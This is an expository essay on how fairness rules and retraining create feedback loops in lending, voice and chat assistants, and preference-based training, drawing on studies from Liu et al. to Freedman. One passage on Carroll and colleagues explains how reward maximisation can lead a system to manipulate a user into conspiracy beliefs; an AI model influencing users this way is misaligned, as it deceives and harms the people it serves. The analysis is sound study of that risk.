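Let $\pi_j(x)$ be the share of group $j$ with credit score $x$, $\rho(x)$ the probability that someone with that score repays, and $\tau_j(x)$ the probability that the bank lends to them. Demographic parity equalises the first of these quantities between groups, and equal opportunity the second:

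$$\beta_j = \sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x), \qquad \text{TPR}_j = \frac{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)\,\tau_j(x)}{\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\rho(x)}.$$

TPR stands for true positive rate. A bank can meet either standard in each round of applications without considering the past or the future. Equal opportunity is harder to check, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### The outcome curve

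Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask what these rules do to a group's average credit score after one round of loans. In their model, a repaid loan changes the borrower's score by $c_+$ and a default changes it by $c_-$. The expected change from a loan is

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x)),$$

and people who don't get a loan keep the same score. For their experiment, Liu and colleagues assumed a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. The expected change is then $225\rho - 150$, which is zero when $\rho = 2/3$. A loan to someone with less than a 67% chance of repaying lowers their expected score.

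The bank has a different break-even point. If it earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, its expected profit is $5\rho - 4$, which is zero when $\rho$ is 80%. If a default costs it 10 units, the break-even point is 10/11, or about 91%.

A bank that cares only about profit therefore refuses everyone below 80%, including people between 67% and 80% who would have gained from a loan. This doesn't lower any group's average score. A fairness rule can push the bank to lower its cutoff for a group, which helps the group until the cutoff reaches 67%. Each loan below that point reduces the group's gain.

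Suppose a small group has 100 members:

| Chance of repaying | People | Expected score change per loan | Bank's expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 70% | 10 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 20 | −37.5 | −1.5 |
| 10% | 40 | −127.5 | −3.5 |

If the bank lends first to the people most likely to repay, the average score across all 100 people rises by 15.8 points after 30 loans and by 16.5 after 40. The gain then shrinks to zero at about 67 loans, and after 80 the average is 16.5 points lower than at the start. Liu and colleagues plot this average change against the selection rate and call the graph the outcome curve. Its slope can only decrease, because each further borrower is less likely to repay than the one before.

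Now add a larger group of 900 people, of whom 720 have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 40% chance. Under all three policies in the next table, the bank lends to 80% of the larger group, whose average score rises by 42 points. The policies differ in what they do to the smaller group:

| Policy | Loans to the smaller group | Change in its average score |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 30 | +15.8 |
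| Equal opportunity | 58 | +9.6 |
| Demographic parity | 80 | −16.5 |

Under equal opportunity, the bank lends to 90% of the would-be repayers in each group, which takes about 58 loans in the smaller group. Demographic parity requires 80. The bank could also equalise lending rates by cutting the larger group's rate to 30%, but that would cost it 225 units of profit, compared with 105 for making 50 extra loans to the smaller group. If the groups were the same size, cutting loans would cost less than adding them, and the common rate would be at most 40%. Demographic parity is therefore most likely to cause overlending when the disadvantaged group is small.

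Liu and colleagues distinguish active harm, where a group's average score falls, from relative harm, where the score ends up lower than it would if the bank sought only profit. In this example, demographic parity causes active harm, while equal opportunity causes only relative harm. They prove that either rule can lead to improvement, stagnation or decline, and that neither is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can even make the bank lend less to that group than it would if it sought only profit. This happens when the group has few reliable borrowers but they are easy to identify, so a bank seeking only profit would already lend to a larger share of them than of the other group's reliable borrowers.

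### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white borrowers. They used real data for the distribution of scores and for how often people with each score fell at least 90 days behind on a debt, but they assumed values for the score changes and the bank's profits.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had about the same effect on that group, and neither lowered its average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the average, because the bank was so cautious that even demographic parity didn't lead to enough bad loans to do so. A very cautious bank also turns away more people who would benefit from a loan, so a fairness rule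 has more room to help.

In the experiment, only one of the two fairness rules did active harm, and only with one of the two sets of bank profits. This does not show that fairness rules generally hurt the groups they are meant to protect.

The case for a fairness rule is stronger when a bank underestimates how likely a disadvantaged group is to repay. Under any of the three policies, the bank then lends to fewer of the group's members than it would with accurate scores. Suppose 20 of the 30 best borrowers in the small group wrongly appear to have only a 50% chance of repaying. A bank that seeks only profit then makes 10 loans instead of 30, and a rule that pushes it to lend more will reach people who benefit. The decision to impose such a rule should therefore depend partly on how much the scores can be trusted.

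The model covers only one round. Liu and colleagues defend this by arguing that designers usually reassess a system after some time, and that over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the bank's decisions. They also suggest choosing the lending policy that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would make 40 loans and give up 5 of its 375 units of profit. But the bank must be able to predict how a loan will affect the borrower.

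### Many rounds of lending

*Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) uses simulation to extend the lending model to many rounds. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes two results.

In a simulation, a bank that followed equal opportunity lent too much to the disadvantaged group, and the gap in credit scores grew wider than it did under a bank that sought only profit. Liu and colleagues had proved that this could happen, although it didn't in their credit data. In the simulation, the disadvantaged group also received many more loans, so whether it was better or worse off depends on whether we judge its welfare by loans or by credit scores.

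The second result is that equal true positive rates at every step don't produce equal rates in total. The arithmetic is the same as in Xu and colleagues' example of a bank with equal approval rates at each step, but here the bank's own decisions can cause the imbalance. Suppose that 100 people in group A and 200 in group B would repay a loan in the first year, and the bank lends to half of these people in each group. Bad loans to other members of group A then reduce the number who would repay to 50, while the number in group B rises to 400. In the second year, the bank lends to 90% of those who would repay in each group. Over both years, it lends to 95 of 150 in group A, or 63%, and 460 of 600 in group B, or 77%.

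### Putting the long-term effect into the objective

If the concern is where groups end up, a designer can make that part of what the system optimises. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, do this for a simulated bank whose potential customers are 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Borrowers who repay become wealthier, and people apply more often if their group is richer or has recently had loans approved. The bank maximises

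$$\text{average profit} - \gamma\,|\mu_M - \mu_F|,$$

where $\mu_M$ and $\mu_F$ are the average wealth of men and women. The weight $\gamma$ rises while there is a gap and falls once the gap closes. For comparison, Palit and colleagues also penalised the difference in true positive rates, which amounts to equal opportunity. These are the results at the end of the simulation, averaged over ten runs:

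| What the bank optimises | Total profit (millions) | Wealth gap | Men's gain in wealth divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit and equal opportunity | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit and equal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |

Requiring equal opportunity made little difference. The bank met the requirement early, the weight on it fell to its minimum, and from then on the bank maximised profit alone. Men started out richer, applied four times as often and received four times as many loans per person, even though the bank approved creditworthy men and women at nearly equal rates. The wealth penalty, by contrast, stayed active because the wealth gap was always at risk of reopening.

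The learning method mattered too. Those results come from a learner that accounted for how its decisions would change who applied. A standard learner with the same wealth penalty ended with a gap of 745, and women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's.

This method cuts the bank's profit by a third, a cost that Palit and colleagues call modest but few banks would. More importantly, a default in their simulation leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so a loan can never make anyone poorer. This rules out the harm that Liu and colleagues identified, and it makes lending to nearly everyone look better than it would if defaults hurt borrowers.

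In another simulated lending test, the long-term policy from *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) kept unfairness close to zero with only a modest loss of utility. All such tests are what *FairSense* (2025) calls "what-if" analyses, and their results are only as reliable as their model of how people respond.

### When a fairer policy later costs the bank less

In the examples so far, fairness costs the bank money. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) examines when a fairer policy could later cost the bank less as well. In its model, a bank chooses how much weight to give fairness, between 0 and 1, and finds the policy that does best on existing data. One round of decisions then changes the applicants' scores, and the bank applies the same policy to those applicants again.

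The answer depends on applicants at the bank's break-even point. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 5, so it breaks even on applicants with a 5/6, or about 83%, chance of repaying. If the bank refuses such an applicant and their score doesn't rise, it can't expect to profit from them next time either. If it lends and they repay, their chance of repaying the next loan might rise to 90%, making that loan worth $0.9 - 5 \times 0.1 = 0.4$ units. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time at no cost. The first loan therefore has an expected profit of zero now but adds about $5/6 \times 0.4 = 0.33$ units later.

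Valdrighi and colleagues' general condition is that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point must leave them, on average, in a state where the decision-maker loses less than if it had refused them. For a bank that loses nothing by refusing people, this holds whenever repayment raises scores. When the condition holds, giving little or no weight to a fairness standard that protects the worst-off group is a mistake, because some larger weight would later be at least as good for both the bank and that group, and better for one of them.

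This comparison leaves out the bank's losses on the first round of extra loans. Those losses are tiny just below the break-even point, so a small step towards fairness is still profitable, but a large one may not be. In tests on the same 2003 credit data, the smallest weight that did at least as well as every larger one lowered the score required of Black applicants from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550 when repayment raised scores by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, respectively. At 550, the losses on the first loans could be substantial.

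### Protecting the worst-off group or equalising groups

Valdrighi and colleagues compare two fairness standards. One minimises the refusal rate of whichever group the bank refuses more often, and the other minimises the difference between the groups' refusal rates. The first never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but a bank can also meet the second by refusing more people in the advantaged group, much as a developer could make an assistant's answers equally good across languages by making the English ones worse.

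In one test, protecting the worst-off group left the score required of white applicants at around 600, while equalising the groups raised it to as high as 700. White applicants made up 88% of the population, so refusing more of them cost the bank more than it gained from lending to more Black applicants. The bank's later losses were lowest when it gave equality no weight. Equalising reduces later losses only if the gain from the disadvantaged group outweighs the loss from the other group, and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the other.

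But trying to protect the worst-off group can also increase inequality. In Palit and colleagues' simulation, rewarding a bank for the poorer group's wealth led to a wealth gap of 3,082, more than twice the gap when the bank was rewarded only for profit. The details of the objective and the learning method can matter more than the principle behind the objective.

### Gains that come from people getting worse

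A decision-maker can become more accurate because its earlier decisions made the people it judges less qualified. Suppose a bank wants accurate decisions and counts refusing someone who would have repaid as an error. If it refuses an applicant with a 50% chance of repaying, the probability of error is 50%. Suppose it lends instead, and the applicant defaults, which lowers their chance of repaying a future loan to 10%. The bank can then refuse their next application with only a 10% probability of error.

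Valdrighi and colleagues reproduced this effect with the credit data by assuming that scores could only fall. As they increased the weight on fairness from zero, the bank lent to more Black applicants and their average qualification fell, while the bank's accuracy improved. They found no improvement when they instead measured the bank's costs by its gains and losses on loans. Equal opportunity can similarly mislead if being refused a loan lowers people's chances of repaying, because those who become unqualified no longer count as wrongly refused.

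A bank's later savings are therefore not evidence that borrowers have benefited. To judge that, we need to know what happens to the people the bank accepts and refuses. In most of these tests, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that a refusal lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. With Liu and colleagues' figures for repayment and default, a loan is then better than a refusal for anyone with at least a 44% chance of repaying. If a refusal left the score unchanged, the threshold would be 67%. Many of the loans that fairness rules require therefore count as helpful or harmful to the people who receive them depending on this assumption. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application may lower a credit score in reality, but by much less than a default does.

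### Counting benefits or counting what they do

Adding up past benefits is not enough to judge fairness over time when those benefits change later prospects. In the example with 1,000 borrowers, demographic parity gives 80 loans per 100 people in each group. Any running total of loans per person would show the groups as equal, although one group's average score has risen by 42 points and the other's has fallen by 16.5.

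A system can track credit scores or wealth instead of past loans. In Alamdari and colleagues' scheme, the status function would then measure people's current position rather than how much they have been given. But a bank doesn't control everything that affects its customers' wealth, so it may be unreasonable to hold it responsible for the whole gap between groups. A more modest standard would compare each group's results with those it would have had under a different lending policy. Unlike tracking past loans, both approaches require a model of cause and effect.

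### Tutoring and career advice

How far these results apply to an assistant depends mainly on what happens when its help fails. Valdrighi and colleagues mention a medical case in which an ineffective treatment does no harm but refusing treatment lets the illness get worse. Everyone in that case does at least as well with treatment as without it, however low their chance of success. Much tutoring is probably similar. A student who doesn't understand an explanation loses a few minutes, while one who gets no help may fall behind, so there is little danger in offering help to everyone.

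The kind of help an assistant gives could still affect how well a group does later. Suppose an assistant tends to give finished answers to one group of students and hints to another. Both groups might be equally satisfied with each response, but the students who worked through the hints might do better on next month's problems. An evaluator who scored only the responses would miss this difference.

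Career advice is more like lending, because following it can leave someone worse off. If dropping out of a course harms a person twice as much as finishing it helps them, encouragement helps only those with at least a 67% chance of finishing, as with the loans. Recommending the course equally often to two groups could harm the one whose members are more likely to run out of money. Steering that group away from the course could create its own feedback loop, since fewer of its members would qualify and a later model might rate them as unsuited to the work.

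Unlike the bank in these models, an assistant can also improve someone's chances, for example by helping them find a grant or a cheaper course. Gohar and colleagues describe a standard, equal improvability, that suits this role better than equal recommendations do. It requires that the same share of rejected people in each group be able to qualify with limited effort. An assistant could aim to reduce the effort people need.

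The warning about accuracy applies to tutoring as well. If a developer judges a tutoring system by how well it predicts which students will pass, the system's score may improve when weak students give up.

Even for lending, the evidence is limited, because none of these studies followed real borrowers after a bank changed its policy. Palit and colleagues explain that ordinary credit datasets record what happened under a single policy, and that testing policies researchers expect to harm people would be unethical.

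The developer of an assistant would need to know how each kind of help affects what people in each group can do months later, compared with similar people who got different help. Ratings and chat logs aren't enough to measure this, because they don't record whether a student passed the exam or an applicant got the job. A developer could randomly give students either hints or full answers, then later test them without the assistant. Career outcomes would take years to measure, and by then the developer would probably have replaced the model.

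## What happens when poorly served users leave?

In most of the lending models, people who fare badly keep applying for loans, but users of a voice assistant that keeps mishearing them can stop using it. They lose whatever help it still gave them, and the developer loses recordings that could have improved the next version for people who speak the same way.

### How training on average error shrinks a group

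Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this loop. In each round, a developer trains a model on data from the current users, who then decide whether to stay. The fraction of group $k$ that stays, $\nu(R_k)$, falls as the group's average error $R_k$ rises. A fixed number of new users, $b_k$, also arrive, so the group's expected size $\lambda_k$ changes as follows:

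$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)} = \lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k) + b_k.$$

If a group's error stays the same, its size settles at $b_k/(1-\nu)$, where $b_k$ is the number of newcomers each round and $\nu$ is the fraction of existing users who stay. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group that loses 10% of its users each round settles at 10,000 users, and one that loses 50% settles at 2,000.

Developers usually choose the model with the lowest average error over all current users, so large groups count for more. When a group shrinks, the next model fits it less well, and more of its members leave. Hashimoto and colleagues call this disparity amplification.

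The loop can start even when the groups begin equal. In one simulation, two clusters of users each start with 1,000 members and receive 1,000 newcomers a round. The model sorts data points into two classes with a straight boundary, and users leave in proportion to its error rate. One boundary works well for both clusters, but the best boundary for either cluster alone is no better than a coin toss for the other. Chance soon makes one cluster slightly smaller, and the next boundary tilts towards the larger one. In most runs, the smaller cluster's accuracy drops quickly after about 300 rounds. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data comes from that cluster.

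### Why an equal split can be unstable

In a simpler example, half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the system must give everyone the same number $\theta$. A user's loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the answer they want, so average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean of the answers current users want. When the groups are equal in size, that mean is 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stay each round, each group keeps about 37% of its members. If each group also gains 1,000 newcomers a round, both stay at about 1,582 users, so the equal split is a fixed point.

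If chance makes the split 51% to 49%, with the +1 group ahead, the mean moves to 0.02. The loss falls to about 0.96 for the larger group and rises to 1.04 for the smaller one, so 38.3% of the larger group and 35.3% of the smaller group stay. The difference in their sizes grows from 63 users to 70 and keeps growing, at first by about 10% a round. The answer eventually drifts to +1. By then the other group has a loss of 4, and fewer than 2% of its members stay.

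Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test. When $K$ groups have equal sizes and equal losses, the split is unstable if

$$\rho\left(\nabla L\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{K(1-\nu)}{-\nu'}.$$

The left side measures how strongly a small change in the mix of users changes the groups' losses. $\nabla L$ lists the slope of each group's loss at the current answer, here 2 and −2. $H$ is the curvature of the average loss, here 2, and $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side is therefore $(2^2 + 2^2)/2 = 4$. The right side measures how much change the flow of users can absorb. $\nu'$ is the slope of the retention function, and the right side is $2(1-e^{-1})/e^{-1} = 2(e-1) \approx 3.4$. Since 4 is larger, the equal split is unstable.

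Equal group sizes would be stable if users left more readily, because most users in any round would then be newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers. If retention were $e^{-2\,\text{loss}}$, the right side would be about 6.4, and a small difference between the groups would shrink by about a third each round. But if the loss is the distance instead of its square, no retention function makes equal sizes stable, because the best answer becomes the larger group's as soon as that group is even slightly ahead.

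### Protecting a group without knowing who is in it

The obvious remedy is to train for the worst-off group, but many services don't know which group their users belong to. Hashimoto and colleagues instead minimise the worst average loss over many reweighted versions of the data, a method called distributionally robust optimisation:

$$\max_{Q:\ D(Q\,\|\,P)\,\le\, r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}], \qquad r = \left(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}} - 1\right)^2.$$

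$P$ is the actual mix of users, $Q$ is a reweighted mix, and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far apart the two are. The developer has to supply only $\alpha_{\min}$, the smallest share of users that a group worth protecting might have. For a share of 20%, the limit $r$ on the divergence is 16. This limit allows $Q$ to consist entirely of any group with at least that share, so no such group's average loss can exceed the worst-case average loss.

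In practice, training leaves out every example whose loss is below a cutoff and, for the rest, minimises the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, losses of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 count as 0, 0.04 and 0.16. In the two-cluster simulation, this kept accuracy at about 80%. Even when the smaller cluster supplied 1% of the data, the model was right about 75% of the time for that cluster.

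The method cannot distinguish a neglected minority from other sources of high loss, such as a few hard cases in a well-served group or people who deliberately submit bad data. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, where the groups that need protection are known and may not be the ones it identifies.

They also tested it with people using a predictive keyboard. They used 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had estimated to be in either African American English or Standard American English. They trained ten simple next-word predictors, five with each method, on tweets that were 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% African American English. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one dialect using one predictor. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use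 the system for their own writing. Fifty workers tried each combination of predictor and dialect, 1,000 in all.

A live experiment would have cost too much, so Hashimoto and colleagues used their retention equation to estimate retention from the answers. For African American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and estimated retention from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English. Retention compounds, so if those rates lasted and newcomers kept arriving at the same pace, the number of users writing African American English would settle at twice the level it would reach with 70% retention.

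The workers were paid to retype other people's tweets and may not have spoken the dialect themselves. People who say they would stay may also still leave. But the workers' comments suggest that they cared more about the completion of slang than of common words, so a developer who tracks only prediction error could miss part of what keeps users.

### Fairness rules that drive a group away

A fairness rule doesn't necessarily break the loop and can even start one. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses almost the same retention equation, but its decision-maker minimises total error subject to a fairness constraint.

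Suppose a tool tells people whether they qualify for a grant, and users leave when it gets their case wrong. In group A 60% of people qualify, and in group B 20% do. The tool can judge everyone correctly, so nobody would leave if it were free to do so. But under a rule of equal approval rates, the developer has to pick one rate for both groups. Each percentage point the rate rises between 20% and 60% lowers the error rate in A by a point and raises it in B by a point. If A has even slightly more users, a developer who minimizes total error will choose 60%. Nobody in A then gets a wrong answer, while 40% of B do and leave. With 1,000 newcomers to each group per round, B settles at 2,500 users and A grows without limit.

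Zhang and colleagues prove that once a group's share of users begins to fall, it keeps falling, under assumptions about how scores are distributed and how the service starts out. This holds for equal approval rates, equal opportunity and a single cutoff score for everyone. In their simulations, one group came to dominate under all three rules, sometimes even when the other had more newcomers.

Equalising the groups' error rates preserved their shares because, in these simulations, errors made people leave. If refusals drove people away, the developer would have to equalise refusals instead. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that, on platforms that match people with one another, fair exposure keeps users only if exposure is why they stay. Stable shares also don't mean good service, since two groups that get equally terrible service will leave at the same rate.

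*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that when a model's predictions alter the data it later learns from, repeated retraining can marginalise a group on the way to a stable model. A model that has stopped changing between versions may therefore still serve some groups poorly.

### People who leave drop out of the averages

An evaluator who averages answer quality over each group's requests excludes users who have left, because they no longer make requests.

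Suppose an assistant serves two groups, A and B, with 100 users each, and every user makes one request a month. Everyone in A gets answers of quality 0.9. In B, the 50 people who write in the standard language also get 0.9, but the 50 who write in a dialect get 0.5. The assistant doesn't change, but 40 of the dialect writers stop using it after the first month.

| What the evaluator averages | Group A | Group B | Gap |
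|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1, all users | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Month 2, remaining users | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Both months, all requests | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Month 2, everyone who started, with 0 for those who left | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Among the remaining users, the gap has shrunk by two-thirds, and average quality over both groups has risen from 0.80 to 0.875. If the last ten dialect writers also left, the monthly gap would be zero. The cumulative average changes more slowly but in the same wrong direction.

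Assigning a score of zero to users who left is right only if they now have no help at all, and some may have found a product that suits them better. A more informative evaluation would follow everyone who joined in a given month, report the share of each group that stayed alongside the quality of the answers it received, and ask some of those who left why they did. It would still miss people who never signed up because a friend told them not to bother.

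### Models that learn from model output

None of these retention studies tracked real users leaving a deployed system. Some observations of language models come from outside the laboratory, but they concern feedback loops other than user departure. Developers train chat assistants largely on web text, including text by people who never use an assistant, so a group can stop using the product and still supply data. But the web now also contains a lot of model output.

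*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the pages that web crawlers could reach in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for AI detectors' errors. The share had been rising by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. It is higher in English than in other languages, which suggests that smaller languages are less exposed so far. But it is highest on the least connected sites, at 27.5%, compared with 11.6% on the most connected. These least connected sites belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and a small community's own writing is probably more common there than on the big platforms.

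These figures measure exposure, not harm. The main worry is model collapse, in which repeated training on model output gradually eliminates rare events. If an expression appears in one document in 1,000, and a model writes 1,000 documents at that rate to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, in which case the successor can't learn it from them. An expression that appears in one document in ten is practically certain to appear in at least one of them.

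In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tested how such retraining affects stereotypes. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, they trained it on biographies it had generated. In the seeded version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of human biographies. In the few-shot version, it wrote new biographies after being shown three human examples. The gender gap below is based on the squared difference between how often the model correctly recognised men's and women's professions. The knowledge score comes from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25.

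| Round | Gender gap, seeded | Knowledge, seeded | Gender gap, few-shot | Knowledge, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual measures show serious damage. This fits the first seeded round, in which the gap grew and the knowledge score barely moved, but by round 3 the model was clearly getting worse in general. They also point out that the model got better at predicting text in every round, but they measured this on each round's own training text, which may simply have become more predictable. In the few-shot version the gap almost returned to its starting point, but this was hardly an improvement for women, because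 the model's overall accuracy at recognising professions fell from 80% to 72% at the same time.

The experiment is harsher than ordinary training because the only human text after the start was the short openings or examples. Earlier work that Proskurina and colleagues cite found that keeping enough human data prevents or weakens collapse. The experiment also tests gender stereotypes, so it provides little evidence about whether rare dialects or minority views would survive.

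### Assistants that change what people want

An assistant can also change the preferences of users who stay. If it persuaded the diner who wanted Thai food to prefer French food, ten French dinners would suit that diner perfectly, and there would no longer be a minority with a claim to a Thai dinner.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains why training may encourage this. In its example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure, so it earns a reward of −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he values each later exposure at 100. Over ten steps the total is 800. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

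Using Bob's initial preferences instead avoids this, but if he already believes in conspiracies when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him that way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing. They also note that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would welcome, so we can't determine from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate. These arguments about incentives don't measure how much any deployed assistant changes its users.

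Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, look at influence on a whole population. In their model, many users and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. The system learns from the users' beliefs and reports a combined estimate, which each user treats as independent evidence even though it already includes their own opinion. With $N-1$ users, the group becomes certain of a false answer if

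$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

where $\lambda_1$ is how much the system trusts each user and $\lambda_2$ how much each user trusts the system. With 100 users, it is enough for both to exceed 0.1. That looks alarmingly easy for a service with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. Fact-checking and other independent evidence also work against lock-in.

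Qiu and colleagues then used a language model to simulate 100 people, who each held an opinion on a controversial topic and consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's views. On one topic, opinions began in two camps and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds. Language models playing people may be easier to sway than real people, so the more interesting evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT models. There, they found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts in users' messages after new GPT versions were released, though in some cases diversity rose over time. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but it doesn't show that anyone's values changed. Diversity would also fall if people with unusual interests stopped using the service, so a test of influence has to follow the same people over time.

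### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go on the market or into service. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures to mitigate any such loops.

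High-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A general chat assistant isn't high-risk merely because it serves many groups, though a version that screens job applicants could be. It is also unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if it stays fixed until its developer releases a retrained successor, and a narrow reading of that phrase would exclude many language models. The rule fits fairly well when a system's errors drive away a group whose data would have corrected those errors, but the article doesn't mention users who leave.

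The rule doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses just listed, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation also allows developers and operators of AI systems to process sensitive personal data, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. An operator might need this permission to find out which groups its former users belonged to.

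## What do today's assistants equalise, and what do tests of them measure?

A developer who is permitted to process sensitive data to detect bias still has to choose what to compare: single responses, pairs of responses to matching prompts, a large pool of responses, or what the same people receive over months. None of the assistant tests described below follows the same users over months. Training methods also involve a choice of what to compare, and in the most common one, people judge a single response against another response to the same prompt.

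### How pooled preferences become majority rule

Developers commonly show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They fit one reward model, which gives every response a score, to everybody's answers together. They then train the assistant to produce responses with high scores. In the usual statistical model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}},$$

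where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If 60% of people prefer A, the best-fitting scores differ by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. Suppose the same 60% and 40% disagree in the same way on a thousand prompts. The majority's answer then scores higher on all thousand, and an assistant that simply maximises the score gives it every time. Nothing in the scores shows that the same people lose each time.

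In practice, developers also penalise the assistant for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting probability of response $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy has

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r_y/\beta}.$$

Suppose the assistant initially gives A and B equally often. With $\beta = 1$, it ends up giving A 60% of the time, in proportion to the votes. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A 98.3% of the time. The same preferences can produce proportional answers or answers close to majority rule, depending on $\beta$, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

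With more than two options, the majority's favourite can lose. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, cites a proof that standard training combines preferences as the Borda count does. In a Borda count, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. Suppose six people rank three responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A. Response A gets 12 points and B gets 14, so B wins even though six of the ten people like A best. Without C, A would have won by 6 to 4, so the outcome depends partly on which other responses were in the comparison. Freedman also warns that the method can give minority preferences too little weight.

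Pooled training gives each comparison equal weight, so a group with 40% of the users but only 10% of the comparisons has the influence of a 10% group. Collecting equal amounts of data from each group fixes that problem, but the majority can still win most of the time, as in the Moral Machine experiment.

### Training for the worst-off group or for a distribution

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single reward model with one for each cluster of similar people, and trains the assistant for whichever cluster has the lowest average reward. Other methods try to match how often people in a population would give each answer. The two approaches differ in the earlier example of 60% and 40% if each person is satisfied only by the answer they prefer and the assistant doesn't know who is asking.

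| Training target | Share of answers that are A | Satisfaction in the majority | Satisfaction in the minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pooled score | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Match the population | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Worst-off group | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the assistant did know who was asking, it could satisfy everyone by giving each person the answer they prefer. This is called steerable pluralism. For separate answers, it looks better than every row in the table, except when users need to hear something they disagree with.

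Both alternatives use a pool of responses as the unit. An assistant trained for the worst-off group can give that group poor answers to every question about religion and compensate with good answers about recipes, because the objective uses an average over all the training prompts. Developers can prevent this by averaging each topic separately, but they then need enough data from each group on each topic.

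### A jury of reward models

Freedman's method, Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, keeps people's preferences separate until the assistant has to answer. It first learns a small set of shared scoring functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward model is a weighted sum of these functions, so adding a person means estimating only a few weights. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that ten comparisons can be enough. When a prompt arrives, the assistant drafts several responses, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

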